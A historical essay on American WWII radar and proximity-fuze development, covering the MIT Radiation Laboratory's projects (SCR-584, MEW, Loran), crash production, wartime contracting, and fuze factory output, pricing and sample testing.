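Finding a building took two failed attempts. By Compton's account, the committee first considered a laboratory of the Carnegie Institution in Washington, but another NDRC project, presumably Tuve's fuze group, was already there and likely to expand. Its next choice was a hangar at Bolling Field, also in Washington. The Army withdrew this offer just before the NDRC was due to approve the contract. Compton telephoned MIT to ask for 11,000 square feet and the use of a hangar at Boston's airport, and within a few hours he had a favorable answer. He later called the earlier failures a blessing, because neither site could have held the laboratory that grew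 from this one. (Compton had an obvious conflict of interest and stayed out of the formal decision.)

To find staff, the committee turned to Ernest Lawrence of the University of California, who had invented the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating atomic particles. He recruited physicists who had built cyclotrons. They were new to radar, but he chose them because cyclotron circuits, like radar circuits, handled large bursts of high-frequency power. Lee DuBridge of the University of Rochester became director, and by mid-December about 30 physicists were at work.

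### Seven groups and one radar

At its first group meeting in November, the laboratory divided the work into seven sections. One built the modulator, which supplied the magnetron with short pulses of high voltage. The others worked on the magnetron, the antenna, the receiver, the cathode-ray display, the klystron and theory. An eighth section put the parts together. The klystron was too weak for a transmitter, but it could supply the faint, steady wave that the receiver mixed with the echo to bring it down to a frequency that ordinary circuits could amplify.

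Section T's parallel teams had explored rival ways of sensing an aircraft, while the Rad Lab's sections were all building parts of the same radar. If seven parts take four weeks each, one team needs 28 weeks to build them in turn, and seven teams working at once need four weeks plus assembly time. But every part has to work, and one late part delays the whole radar. Dividing the work this way also requires early agreement on what each part must do. The magnetron made that easier, because its wavelength and power were known from the start and each section could design for them.

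The staff switched on their first radar set on the roof of an MIT building on 4 January 1941, two days before the deadline they had set themselves for a working radar. Within minutes it picked up echoes from the Boston skyline across the river. But large buildings are far easier to detect than an aircraft. The set also used separate antennas to transmit and receive, with a screen between them, and a fighter had room for only one antenna.

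Sharing an antenna is difficult because the outgoing pulse can destroy the crystal that detects the echo. The set needs a switch that protects the receiver during the pulse and then lets it recover almost immediately. Each microsecond of delay hides everything within another 164 yards, a serious problem for a fighter that must follow a bomber until the pilot can see it. The Naval Research Laboratory had already developed such a switch for longer waves, so the Rad Lab knew that a single antenna could work. Jim Lawson, one of the few staff members with a background in amateur radio, led the work on a 10-cm version that used a klystron tube as a buffer. The switch worked on 10 January, six days after the first echoes.

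The equipment first flew on 10 March, in a B-18 bomber with a Plexiglas nose that let microwaves through. The radar proved good at finding ships and submarines, which had not been the aim. The Joint Board dates this discovery to the first flight, while other accounts date it to 27 March, when the crew detoured to a submarine base in Connecticut and detected surfaced submarines at three miles.

The laboratory had a microwave radar in the air about four months after it opened. Before the end of May, it handed an experimental night-fighter set to a large company to engineer for production. But according to the Joint Board, industry delivered no microwave equipment for operational use in 1941.

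### The XT-1 tracking radar

Anti-aircraft radar is a useful example because its dates are known from the first experiment to the battlefield. British and Canadian designers planned to add microwave radar to the existing system, in which operators tracked the target by hand. A Rad Lab team that included Louis Ridenour, Ivan Getting and Lee Davenport wanted the antenna to track the target automatically.

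The Radiation Laboratory used conical scanning to keep the antenna pointed at the aircraft. The antenna's beam points slightly to one side of its axis and rotates around it, tracing out a cone. If the aircraft is on the axis, its echo stays equally strong throughout the rotation. If the aircraft is above the axis, the echo is strongest when the beam points up and weakest when it points down. The timing of this variation gives the direction of the pointing error, and the size of the variation gives the size of the error. The circuits turn this information into commands for motors, which move the antenna until the variation disappears. This method lets a radar locate an aircraft much more precisely than the width of its beam would suggest.

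The team moved the antenna with a powered gun turret borrowed from General Electric's work on the B-29 bomber. Boston had too little air traffic to provide regular targets, so Dave Griggs, a Harvard geologist, flew his own light plane around Cambridge. On 31 May 1941 the radar followed an aircraft automatically for the first time.

In June DuBridge approved buying a truck to carry the equipment, and by September the team had mounted a 48-inch dish on the turret. They called the truck-mounted radar XT-1 and intended it for further research, but service trials changed their plans. The truck went to Fort Hancock, New Jersey, in late November. The attack on Pearl Harbor interrupted the trials, and the Army's Coast Artillery Board began its formal evaluation at Fort Monroe, Virginia, in February 1942.

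At Fort Monroe the Army connected XT-1 to a new electronic computer from Bell Laboratories, which predicted where the aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In some 60 tracking runs, the radar's probable error (half of all errors are smaller than this) was less than 0.06 degrees in direction and about 20 yards in range. At a distance of 10,000 yards, 0.06 degrees is about 10 yards. A proximity fuze went off about 23 yards from an aircraft, so the radar was accurate enough to make good use of the fuze, provided the computer also predicted well. In firing tests, guns under this system shot down towed targets, which take no evasive action, with as few as eight rounds, though the average was higher.

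The Board judged XT-1 better than any radar it had tested for this purpose. On 2 April 1942 the Signal Corps ordered 1,256 units under the name SCR-584, and the order later grew to nearly 1,700.

### From the order to Anzio

FortWiki's *SCR 584* dates the first production model to May 1943, 13 months after the order. InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584* (1943), an Army laboratory's progress report from that August, describes the first production models from General Electric and Westinghouse as still in design approval tests at Camp Davis, North Carolina. Both accounts can be right if the first set left the factory in May and the Army was still checking the design in August.

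The SCR-584's first use in combat is a little less certain. FortWiki puts it at Anzio, the Allied beachhead in Italy, in February 1944, and the American Physical Society's *Historic Site* page also gives Anzio in 1944. The Joint Board, however, wrote that battalions with the new equipment had served in Africa, Sicily and Italy. The fighting in Africa ended in May 1943 and in Sicily that August, when the Army was still testing the first factory sets. Any SCR-584s in those places are therefore more likely to have guarded ports and bases after the fighting, and Anzio remains the best candidate for first combat use.

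| Stage | Date | Months from October 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic tracking of an aircraft | 31 May 1941 | 7 |
| Formal trials of XT-1 at Fort Monroe | February 1942 | 16 |
| Order for 1,256 sets | 2 April 1942 | 18 |
| First production set | May 1943 | 31 |
| Design approval tests still in progress | August 1943 | 34 |
| First combat, at Anzio | February 1944 | 40 |

The SCR-584 took more than three years to reach combat, compared with 29 months for the fuze. It had a convincing prototype after 16 months, almost exactly as long as the fuze took to reach that stage, but then needed another two years to reach combat. Of its milestones, only the first factory set fell within the two to three years that the fuze might suggest as a rule of thumb for wartime electronics. Mass production is harder to date, but it was probably only becoming routine after about three years, because the Army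 planned extra tests of newly delivered sets until mid-November 1943, 37 months after the start. The time to combat is four years if counted from February 1940, when the magnetron first worked in Birmingham.

Other equipment from the laboratory reached the field faster. Microwave radars for harbor defense went to North Africa with the invasion in November 1942, 25 months after the start. But engineers had built them by hand rather than wait for a production line.

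The Rad Lab designed the SCR-584's tracking system and built the prototype. Camp Evans, the Army laboratory in New Jersey that wrote the 1943 progress report, tested the production sets and specified changes to them. *Camp Evans-developed radar key at Anzio, Italy* (Carl, 2004), a newspaper article, credits the radar to Camp Evans. Since 22 of the 40 months came after the production order, the Army's engineers and the two manufacturers had a large part in determining when the radar reached the troops.

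### Why copies did not work

After Pearl Harbor the laboratory found that copying a prototype's physical design did not guarantee that the copy would perform as well. In high-frequency circuits the position of a wire matters as well as what it connects, because signals can leak between nearby wires. Two receivers built from the same diagram can therefore behave differently, and the people who built the first may not know which details made it work.

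The progress report on the SCR-584 describes such a case. Rad Lab staff visited General Electric's plant and found that one tube in several receivers was producing an unwanted oscillation at about 220 MHz. Later stages amplified this into a false signal in the servo channel, the part of the receiver that serves the tracking motors. The Army's engineers asked for small resistors in the leads of two tubes and for one wire to be rerouted away from a sensitive part of the circuit. The changes were minor, but finding the fault required an understanding of how the receiver should work.

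To check that later sets matched the first ones, the Army's laboratory recommended sending the first set each manufacturer delivered in each of the next four months to Camp Davis for test runs against aircraft. It also planned to run one set eight hours a day for a total of 5,000 hours, which would take 625 days, until the spring of 1945. The Army was using the radar in combat long before that test could have shown how well the equipment lasted, a risk that a peacetime buyer would probably not have taken.

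Manufacturers also had to turn laboratory equipment into something soldiers could use in the field. The finished SCR-584 weighed 10 tons, according to FortWiki. Thirteen men could set it up and get approximate readings in two hours, but accurate alignment took four more. By August 1943, while the first production sets were still being tested, the Signal Corps had asked for a repackaged version that was easier to move. The existing components and their housing weighed about 5,900 pounds, too much for the proposed trailer. The Joint Board considered this sort of redesign industry's great achievement in microwave radar, and noted that manufacturers often had to make major changes after production had begun.

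### Building by hand for combat

Preparing a factory took months, and even good engineering could not give the armed forces new equipment during that time. Small batches would have helped, but no existing organization wanted to make them. Military research groups thought their job was over once they had demonstrated a device, and procurement agencies objected to buying equipment not yet standardized for mass production.

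In September 1941 the NDRC authorized a workshop for building models, which became the Research Construction Company. (The Joint Board gives November, perhaps because that is when the shop opened.) The shop had hardly started on models when the war changed its purpose. About ten days after Pearl Harbor, the Signal Corps asked for 50 harbor-defense radars like a prototype already running in Boston. Five of these sets went to North Africa, where their microwaves could detect German aircraft flying low to stay beneath the coverage of long-wave radar.

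Crash procurement, also called the "red ticket" program, soon became the company's main work. Between 1943 and 1945 it supplied the Army and Navy with more than $30 million worth of equipment. That was 22 percent of the money allocated to Division 14, the NDRC's radar division.

Crash procurement suited radar much better than it would have suited the fuze. A gun crew uses up a fuze with every shot, so a few dozen handmade fuzes would have made no difference to the Navy. A radar set can be used night after night, and many aircraft or ships can benefit from a single set. At the end of 1943, twelve aircraft with H2X, a 3-cm radar for bombing through cloud, were leading 90 percent of American strategic bombing missions. Bombs typically missed by about two miles, but the alternative in cloudy weather was often not to bomb at all.

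The Microwave Early Warning radar, or MEW, shows how much time hand-building could save. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at the laboratory, conceived it in the months after Pearl Harbor, when a Japanese air attack on the West Coast seemed possible. Its antenna was 25 feet wide and produced a beam only 0.8 degrees across, close to the value given by dividing the wavelength by the width. A row of 106 small antennas fed the reflector. Early versions sent strong signals to the sides, so an aircraft several degrees away could appear to be straight ahead. In May 1942 Alvarez added a second set of small antennas between those in the first and reversed alternate ones, which suppressed the stray signals.

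The complete radar weighed 66 tonnes and needed eight trucks. In the summer of 1943 General Electric received an order for 100, but nobody expected delivery before early 1945. The Rad Lab agreed to build five by hand. The first was in place at Start Point, on the south coast of England, in January 1944, about a year before the factory sets were due. On 20 March, before its communications were installed, trainee operators tracked a formation far out over the Atlantic. The formation turned out to be fourteen lost B-17 bombers with 140 men aboard. Their pilots were preparing to ditch, and controllers guided them home. The Start Point set directed fighters during the Normandy landings, and another, rebuilt to travel on seventeen vehicles, landed in France six days after the invasion.

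None of General Electric's 100 sets arrived in time for wartime operations, so the five handmade sets were the only MEWs used in the war. If the Army had waited for the factory, it would have had no MEW in 1944. It still needed the factory order, because nobody in mid-1943 could know when the war would end, and five sets would not have been enough for a longer war.

The Rad Lab often shipped its handmade equipment before anyone had tested it systematically, so the scientists who had built it went along to install it, fix it and work out how best to use it. In September 1943 the lab opened a British branch to do this work. The branch grew to about 100 people, most of them at air bases.

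The laboratory saved a year by building the fourth MEW by hand, but divided command then wasted several months of it. General Hap Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, sent the set to the Pacific island of Saipan despite urgent demand in Europe. The local air commander preferred to keep it for Iwo Jima, which American forces had not yet captured, and the Navy considered the existing defenses adequate, so the set stayed in its crates for months. On the night of 27 November 1944, Japanese aircraft flew in below the coverage of the older radars. That attack and the ones that followed destroyed eleven B-29s and killed 45 Americans. Admiral Nimitz gave the MEW top priority on 3 December. Engineers had to bulldoze a trail up a mountain and blast off its peak to make a site, and the radar became fully operational on 3 January 1945.

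### The argument over growth

Until December 1941, DuBridge half expected the laboratory to close in 1942. After the United States entered the war, it was clear that the services would need engineering, small-batch production, installation, training and repairs as well as research. DuBridge estimated that this would take 3,000 people, six times as many as he had.

Some industrial members of the Microwave Committee, which included representatives of Bell Laboratories, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry, opposed the expansion. They argued that the laboratory was intruding on industry's business and was not set up to do engineering. Their firms stood to lose work to a government-funded rival, but the second objection was reasonable. The laboratory had about 500 people, and the physicists who ran it had little experience of manufacturing. Alfred Loomis argued for what he called a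 "follow through" policy, under which the people who developed a radar would stay with it until it was in use. The committee sided with him and recommended a severalfold increase in scientists and engineers.

The staff then had to decide how to organize a much larger laboratory. Bowen, drawing on British experience, proposed three self-contained units for ground, ship and airborne radar, each developing its own components. The component specialists objected because they wanted to keep working together and to see how their parts performed in practice. Separate units would presumably also have duplicated much of each other's work.

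DuBridge's compromise, adopted in March 1942, kept divisions for components and created others for complete systems. The systems divisions relied on the component divisions for parts, which caused friction but forced their specialists to cooperate. DuBridge and his senior colleagues also built the divisions around the strongest scientists available instead of fitting people to an ideal organization chart. The laboratory had more than 1,000 staff by the end of 1942 and peaked at 3,897 in August 1945.

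The fault in the SCR-584 receivers is evidence for Loomis's policy, because Rad Lab staff found it in General Electric's plant more than a year after the Army had ordered the radar. The MEW is further evidence. Still, nobody can say how well the companies would have done with the same money and people. The companies may also have had better arguments than those that survive, since the main history, Guerlac's *Radar in World War II*, is the laboratory's own.

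### Projects that changed direction

The laboratory was founded to develop a night-fighter radar, but that project lost its priority within a year. By mid-1941 German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than Allied shipyards could replace them. In July Denis Robinson arrived from Britain's radar laboratory with instructions to get the Americans working on submarine detection. DuBridge began to phase out the night-fighter project, and by the fall the laboratory had at least five radars for finding ships from the air, each for a different type of aircraft. The laboratory could change quickly because the March flights had already shown that the same equipment detected submarines, and most of the components served equally well for either purpose.

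The navigation system, Loran, changed even more. Pairs of ground stations sent out synchronized pulses, and a navigator found his position by measuring the difference in their arrival times. The group first planned to use 30 MHz. In the summer of 1941 it discovered that lower-frequency signals reflected from the upper atmosphere were steady enough to give accurate positions more than 1,000 miles away, and it switched to 2 MHz. The wavelength at that frequency is 150 metres, so a laboratory founded to develop microwaves produced one of the war's main long-wave systems. Only 73 people worked on Loran, and its first four stations began regular service on 1 October 1942, two years after the committee took up the idea.

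XT-1 led to a system for landing aircraft in poor visibility. Alvarez, who was a pilot, watched the radar track a plane in August 1941 and realized someone on the ground could use the same measurements to talk a pilot down. The first tests failed because the radar sometimes followed the aircraft's reflection in the ground and showed the aircraft below the runway. To make the system safe, Alvarez and Loomis had to replace the single tracking radar with a 10-cm set to manage traffic and two 3-cm sets with narrow, fan-shaped beams, one for height and one for direction. The new design succeeded in field tests in England in 1943.

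Some good projects were finished late. Eagle, a bombing radar with a beam narrow enough to distinguish city blocks, used the same kind of antenna as the MEW. Competing priorities and doubts about the unusual antenna delayed it too long for much use in Europe, though one wing of B-29s used it against Japan in 1945.

Project Cadillac was the largest of all. Ships' radars could not detect aircraft below the horizon, and Japanese pilots exploited this by flying low. In June 1942 an interservice committee recommended putting a radar in an aircraft, but the work remained small for 20 months, until the Navy made a formal request in February 1944. Nine of the laboratory's eleven divisions then contributed to a system that carried a one-megawatt radar in a torpedo bomber and sent its picture to a ship over a link derived from television. The first production system was ready in March 1945, 13 months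 after the request, so the engineering took less time than the delay before it. By then the laboratory had more than four years of experience, thousands of staff, and components that had not existed in 1940. The system doubled the range at which a ship could detect low-flying aircraft, but it reached the fleet too late to affect the outcome of the war.

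## Contract and factory records: how production grew

American factories delivered about 500 proximity fuzes a day in October 1942 and more than 40,000 a day by the end of 1944. The scientific agencies paid for the research, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance paid for most of the growth in production and also bought fuzes for the Army and the British. The agencies and the Bureau needed different contracts because the agencies were paying laboratories for research effort, while the Bureau was buying finished fuzes from factories.

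### Research contracts

OSRD's contracts protected universities against losing money on war research. The agency repaid a contractor's actual costs, even if the work cost more than expected. It also added an allowance for overhead, such as space, heating and administrators' time, which project budgets tend to leave out, but it paid no profit. For example, if a laboratory spent $100,000 on wages and $50,000 on equipment, and overhead was set at half of wages, the government would pay $200,000, even if the research produced nothing useful.

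Under the usual patent clause, a contractor could keep the patent on an invention it made with public money, and the government could use the invention for military purposes without paying a royalty. A shorter clause let the government decide who would own the patent. Companies cared which clause applied because, under the shorter one, a radio manufacturer that lent its best engineers to the war could lose the rights to inventions close to its main business.

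The Rad Lab started with a $455,000 contract of this kind, which the NDRC approved on 25 October 1940. Its contracts eventually totaled $106.8 million, about 235 times as much and roughly a fifth of all OSRD spending. The services bought about $1.35 billion of equipment built to its designs, so the laboratory cost about 8 percent as much as the equipment. This ratio is only a rough measure of research cost, because some of the laboratory's money went to installation and training, and the equipment's price included considerable engineering by the manufacturers. For the Navy's fire-control radars, Howeth puts development at about $14 million and equipment at about $400 million, a ratio of 3.5 percent. By either ratio, a failed line of research cost little compared with a factory order.

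### Ordering before the design was finished

Until 1940 the Navy bought under a law of 1861. It had to advertise what it wanted, collect bids and choose the lowest bidder whose goods met the specification. Howeth calls this slow and cumbersome, but the paperwork could move quickly. Rowland and Boyd describe one type of ordnance contract that took about two weeks to complete once the bids were open. The greater obstacle for a device like the fuze was that nobody could write the specification. A company can hardly quote a fixed price for something whose design will change next month, and after the First World War the government had banned contracts that paid cost plus a percentage. (Those contracts had rewarded firms for running up costs.)

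In June 1940 Congress let the Navy negotiate with a company of its choice, pay the company's costs plus a fixed fee, and advance up to 30 percent of the price. The Navy could also tell a manufacturer to start work by sending a letter of intent, in which it promised to cover the manufacturer's expenses up to a set limit if no contract followed. Section T was created two months later, so the fuze program was never subject to the old rules.

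The Crosley Corporation, which made radios and refrigerators in Cincinnati, shows how the new rules worked. According to *Crosley Corporation in World War Two*, an online company history, the Navy first approached the firm in October 1941. In November Crosley set aside 600 square feet and fifteen engineers, and late that month it received a letter of intent. In December it took an order for 500 fuzes, moved the work into a former refrigerator plant, and agreed to a long-term production contract that the parties did not sign until late 1942. The history is not reliable on every detail, since it describes a visit to Crosley by a scientist from the Applied Physics Laboratory months before that laboratory existed. *VT Fuzes* dates the Navy's first production contract to February 1942, when it went to Crosley just after the trial in which 52 percent of the fuzes worked. In both accounts, Crosley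 began work well before the fuze's design was settled.

Rowland and Boyd write that the Navy committed more than $50 million on the same basis, before anyone had fired a fuze at a real target, which first happened in April 1942. Howeth gives the same figure for spending on development and factories before the first service test, which may mean the trial on the USS Cleveland that August. In both accounts, the Navy was paying for factories before it knew whether the fuze would work against aircraft.

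Under what the Navy called a facilities contract, the Bureau paid for a plant or its machine tools and kept ownership while the manufacturer used them. The manufacturer therefore did not have to risk its own capital on a product with no civilian market. After the war, it could buy three-year-old tools for a little over half their original price.

Allard's account of the spending power of Section T's technical leaders relies on the memory of Wilbur Goss, a former assistant director of the Applied Physics Laboratory. Tuve told his staff that he wanted them to save time, not money. But the technical leaders' spending authority covered only development. The Bureau of Ordnance controlled the much larger production budget, and its chief let his production officers cut any procedure that threatened to slow output.

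At first, development and production interfered with each other. Many plants held a development contract from OSRD and a production contract from the Bureau, and OSRD's scientists kept giving advice to engineers trying to run an assembly line. With experience, they divided the duties. OSRD's people handled research, testing and quality control, company engineers ran the lines, the Bureau's research division approved design changes, and eight naval officers supervised production. Because the design kept changing, the plants also ran small pilot lines beside the main ones.

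Looser rules had drawbacks, and the Navy soon added new checks. From the end of December 1941, a contract above $200,000 needed approval from the Secretary's office, and one above $500,000 also needed clearance from the War Production Board, the agency that controlled the use of factories and materials. The Bureau of Ordnance could not keep a letter of intent in force for more than 60 days without approval.

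The Bureau of Ships, which bought most of the Navy's other electronics, had more trouble. Before July 1944 it began 70 percent of its negotiations with a letter of intent or a maximum price that it would lower later. It had little experience pricing radar, and the specifications kept changing. After an investigation, the Navy moved this buying from the Bureau's electronics division to a new contract division under a civilian. Between November 1942 and September 1945 the Bureau ordered about $4 billion of electronic equipment and canceled roughly a quarter of it. (Howeth prints the cancellations as $1,058,400, but his other totals roughly balance only if he meant $1,058.4 million.) Another $400 million of equipment remained undelivered, and the Navy could not recover most of that money because manufacturers had already spent it on materials and half-finished sets.

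### Testing the fuze figures

*VT Fuzes* gives the value of the Navy's fuze contracts for each year, along with scattered figures for deliveries.

| Year | Contracts | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | $60 million | About 500 a day in October |
| 1943 | $200 million | Almost 2 million in total by the end of the year |
| 1944 | $300 million | More than 40,000 a day by the end of the year |
| 1945 | $450 million | More than 22 million in total by the end of the war |

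The contracts add up to $1.01 billion, or about $46 for each of the 22 million fuzes. Rowland and Boyd also say that the price of a fuze fell from $732 in the experimental stage to $18 in 1945. Expensive early fuzes could explain why the average is higher than the final price, but $450 million at $18 each would buy 25 million fuzes, more than the factories built in the entire war.

Including 1944 does not explain the difference either. The factories delivered about 20 million fuzes in 1944 and 1945 together, which at $18 each would have cost $360 million, but the Navy's contracts for the two years came to $750 million.

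The gap most likely arises because the yearly figures record orders placed, while the $18 is what the Navy paid for a late fuze from a plant already running. Some of the 1945 orders were probably for fuzes that the Navy canceled when Japan surrendered. Part of the money may have paid for buildings and tools, and $18 may have been the price of the cheapest model. The "last year of the war" could also mean the government's fiscal year, which ran from July 1944 to June 1945. The published totals are not detailed enough to determine how much each cause contributed. The $46 is best treated as a rough upper limit on what the Navy paid per fuze, and the $18 as the price of one additional fuze at the end of the war.

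Howeth repeats the series but gives only $50 million for the final year, which would make the total $610 million. He or his printer probably dropped a digit, since he relied on Rowland and Boyd, who call the last year's spending the highest of the war. He also dates the $18 price to 1944.

Allard writes that Admiral Hussey took a considerable risk on the first production contract, worth $85 million, but gives no date for it. That is more than all the fuze contracts of 1942 combined. Hussey became head of the Bureau in 1943, well after the first orders to Crosley, and by the end of that year the Navy had almost 2 million fuzes. He may have approved the contract in an earlier post, or it may have been the first large one of his own term, with deliveries spread over several years. The $50 million that the Navy had committed by the spring or summer of 1942 is therefore better evidence than the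 $85 million of how much it risked at first.

The price of a fuze fell from $732 to $18, about as fast as one would expect for a new product made in enormous numbers. Total output doubled about 15 times between Crosley's first order for 500 fuzes and the end of the war. If the price fell over that whole span, it dropped 21 percent with each doubling, close to the 20 percent that aircraft makers had found for labor in the 1930s. If fuzes still cost $732 when the factories had built 5,000, the drop was 26 percent per doubling. The later fuzes were smaller and different models, so the fall in price reflects redesign as well as practice.

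The tubes became cheaper too. Sylvania, which made most of them, first charged $5.50 each. At that price, the five tubes in a fuze cost $27.50, more than the whole fuze cost in 1945. By then the Navy was paying less than 40 cents a tube.

### The firms that built them

Five companies assembled the fuzes. In *The American Automobile Industry in World War Two*, Jackson, who also wrote the Crosley history, reproduces the Bureau of Ordnance's count for each of their plants. The shares below are calculated from those figures.

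| Company | Peacetime products | Fuzes built | Share | Used up in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | Radios | 5.88 million | 26.6% | 1.8% |
| Sylvania | Tubes and lamps | 5.68 million | 25.7% | 1.1% |
| Crosley | Radios and refrigerators | 5.21 million | 23.6% | 2.1% |
| McQuay-Norris | Car parts | 2.86 million | 13.0% | 0.7% |
| Eastman Kodak | Cameras and film | 2.44 million | 11.1% | 3.7% |

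Three-quarters of the fuzes thus came from firms that already made radios or tubes, but the parts came from a much wider group. By the end of 1944 the Bureau had direct contracts with 87 companies running 110 plants and, counting subcontractors, there were more than 2,000 suppliers. Hoover, the vacuum-cleaner company, made mercury switches and batteries. General Electric made fuze tubes in a Cleveland plant that had produced Christmas-tree lamps. Jackson also lists a food packer, a brush company, a fireworks company and National Cash Register among the suppliers, though he doesn't say what each made.

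These companies had capacity for the work partly because the government had halted their usual business. In March 1942 the War Production Board issued order L-44-a, which required manufacturers to stop making civilian radios by 22 April. Crosley had started four months earlier in an empty refrigerator plant, so the order does not explain how the program began. It helps explain the later expansion, since Sylvania and the other tube makers did not reach high volume until September. RCA's plant in Bloomington, Indiana, which had made radios before the war, eventually built 3.5 million fuzes.

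The ban did not reserve any of this capacity for fuzes. Crosley also built about 64,000 field radios for the Army during the war, as well as gun sights for the Navy. By July 1942 the Navy's radar production was falling behind schedule, and sections of the same naval office could be competing for one manufacturer. The Army and Navy responded by creating a joint agency to speed up electronic production. The agency was reorganized that October, and a year later it had more than 1,000 staff, 350 of whom worked in the field with some 5,000 manufacturers. The staff found scarce parts, obtained higher priorities for urgent equipment and kept skilled workers out of the draft. Thousands of firms could make parts, but the Navy trusted few to build a whole radar, and its first monthly production reports showed that 14 of its 44 electronic contracts accounted for 93 percent of the total value.

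### Testing by the lot

Testing a fuze destroyed it, so the Navy could test only samples. At first it fired a tenth of each day's output. Over the whole war it used 388,324 fuzes in tests, or 1.8 percent of the total, according to the count Jackson reproduces.

The smaller share was not a weaker test, because the accuracy of a sample depends mainly on how many fuzes it contains and hardly at all on what fraction of the output they represent. A tenth of 500 fuzes is 50. If 70 percent of all fuzes work, the success rate in a sample of 50 will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. At 40,000 a day, 1.8 percent is about 700 fuzes, and the typical error falls below 2 points. (Porter's memory of crews firing more than 600 rounds a day at the height of the program fits this well.)

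The Navy tested a much larger share of some fuzes than of others. McQuay-Norris built only fuzes for small howitzers, in very long runs, and used less than 1 percent of them in tests. Kodak tested 13 percent of the Mk 33 fuzes it made for the British Navy, and Crosley tested 46 percent of a batch of 621 for the Army's 120-mm gun. Short runs of a new model need proportionally more testing, for the reason just given, and the British naval fuzes had also been difficult to get into production.

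In Jackson's totals, the fuzes shipped and the fuzes tested add up exactly to the fuzes built, with none left over as failures. "Built" therefore probably means "accepted." The record doesn't show how many fuzes the factories scrapped or how much labor went into the scrapped ones.

Crosley's first tests were small and easy to misread. In January 1942 the Navy fired Crosley's first four groups of ten fuzes. One fuze worked in the first group and four in the second, which had a more firmly mounted capacitor. None worked in the third and fourth, because an aluminum shortage had led the company to use brass for the nose, and at least some of the shells tumbled in flight. The firmer mounting probably helped, but with ten fuzes in each group, chance alone would produce a gain that large about 15 percent of the time. Crosley had also changed several things at once. It then agreed with the scientists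 to make one change at a time and test each before making the next, and the program's engineers had to approve every change in advance.

Some faults came from the factory. More fuzes failed during the humid Cincinnati summer of 1942, and Crosley installed air conditioning. The Bureau of Standards tested a sample from each lot of the fuzes it had developed for bombs and rockets, exposing it to heat, cold, damp and sudden jolts.

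The program could close a production line over bad results. In a September 1944 letter quoted in *APL and the VT Fuze*, Tuve described a company that had made two million tubes with poor electrical characteristics. The fuzes built with them varied too much, so early in 1943 the program set the tubes aside and stopped production, although it was short of tubes and had already paid for these.

### One design in several factories

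About 11 million fuzes, half of the five companies' total output, were from the T80 family, designed for small howitzers. RCA, Sylvania, Kodak and McQuay-Norris all made them. Crosley and Sylvania both made the Mk 32, the model that shot down the first Japanese bomber. National Carbon had developed the battery that activated when the gun fired, and by the end of the war Kodak and Hoover were also making batteries for the program. The companies could not have done this without sharing their drawings and methods.

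The accounts give little detail about how the companies shared methods. Allard says that German firms found it very hard to cooperate with each other and calls this a notable contrast with the fuze program, but he gives no example of one American firm helping another. Most of the exchange probably went through the Applied Physics Laboratory, which coordinated work at all the plants. Secrecy would have encouraged this. Officials gave instructions by word of mouth where they could, and at Crosley the workers in one room did not know what those in the next were making. Rowland and Boyd write that in ordnance production generally, the Bureau collected useful methods from one contractor, such as a way to adapt an old machine tool, and passed them to others with the same problem.

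An episode from early 1945 shows how fast a design change could reach production. German V-1 flying bombs were approaching Antwerp so low that shells that missed them landed before their self-destruct switches operated, and the enemy might have recovered a fuze. *Crosley Corporation in World War Two* reports that the laboratory designed a new switch in two days of continuous work. Kodak built it in Rochester, and aircraft carried the switches to Cincinnati, where Crosley was assembling the fuzes.

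Companies had less to lose by cooperating than they would have in peacetime. The government was the only customer for fuzes, owned many of the machines, and ordered more than any one plant could make. A firm that expected to sell tubes or radios after the war still had reason to be careful about what it taught its rivals. These accounts don't show how much the companies held back.

### Capacity and its causes

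Output grew about eightyfold between October 1942 and the end of 1944, doubling roughly every four months. Figures for parts suggest that it kept growing after that. When Japan surrendered, three companies were making a total of 101,000 batteries a day. At their peak, Hoover and Jefferson Electric made 100,000 mercury switches a day, and Sylvania made 400,000 to 500,000 tubes, enough for 80,000 to 100,000 fuzes. The whole American tube industry had made about 600,000 tubes a day before the war. These separate industries were each making enough parts for about the same number of fuzes, so the factories could probably have supported twice the output of late 1944.

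The causes of this growth are harder to establish. Much of it followed demand. By Jackson's figures, about 13.6 million of the fuzes, more than 60 percent, were for howitzers, and the Allies could not use them against ground troops until late 1944. *APL and the VT Fuze* reports that the Army requested a million fuzes and transferred the money for them as early as September 1942, but *VT Fuzes* dates the Army's request for artillery fuzes to late 1943. If the later date marks the start of large orders, the modest output of 1943 may partly reflect how many fuzes the Navy wanted. The production totals are not enough to distinguish limited demand from a shortage of parts, or to separate the effects of the halt in civilian radio production, government money and a simpler design, which all came within about a year.

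The tube makers are a better comparison, because they worked for the same program during the same years. In his 1944 letter, Tuve wrote that five companies had each designed a tube rugged enough for a working fuze. One company never got beyond laboratory quantities, despite two years of expensive pilot lines. Another reached 4,000 tubes a day at most, and a third stuck at 20,000 because its design did not suit fast production. A fourth made the two million tubes that the program set aside. The remaining company, which must be Sylvania, was making 260,000 a day. It eventually spread the work over 23 plants, many in small Pennsylvania towns.

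All five companies had a working design and government backing, yet Sylvania, the largest producer, made 65 times as many tubes a day as the one that reached 4,000. Tuve's explanation was that some features of a design limit production in ways nobody can predict. Sylvania may also have had better managers, and its early success would have brought it more money and machines. If Tuve was right, the program was wise to pay for several designs at once. For example, if each design had an independent one in five chance of being suitable for mass production, backing five companies instead of one would have raised the chance of at least one success from 20 percent to about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵).

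## Comparison cases: similar devices that came late or failed

The proximity fuze and microwave radar both succeeded, so a list of what they had in common cannot show why. Suppose that eight of ten fast programs worked under loose contracts. If eight of ten slow programs did too, the contracts probably made little difference. Historians can seldom count the slow programs, because few organizations pay for a history of something that didn't work.

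Germany and Britain both worked on proximity fuzes during the war. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which bought the American fuze, also had an older secret device, a magnetic torpedo exploder, that failed badly in service.

### Germany: dozens of designs and no fuze

German firms and laboratories worked on at least 30 proximity fuzes, perhaps as many as 50, and none entered service. The work had begun by November 1939, when British intelligence received the design of a German prototype in the Oslo Report, an anonymous package of technical secrets.

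Allard attributes Germany's technical failures to organization. He writes that its military leaders scattered projects among competing groups, did not clearly define what they needed, and were not closely involved in the work, and that its scientists felt little urgency. At Section T, by contrast, Tuve demanded "constant and unsolicited" advice from experienced officers in September 1941, because he thought it absurd to expect civilians to foresee every difficulty with a new weapon.

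This is a plausible account with little evidence behind it. Allard was describing German war research in general and named no German fuze project.

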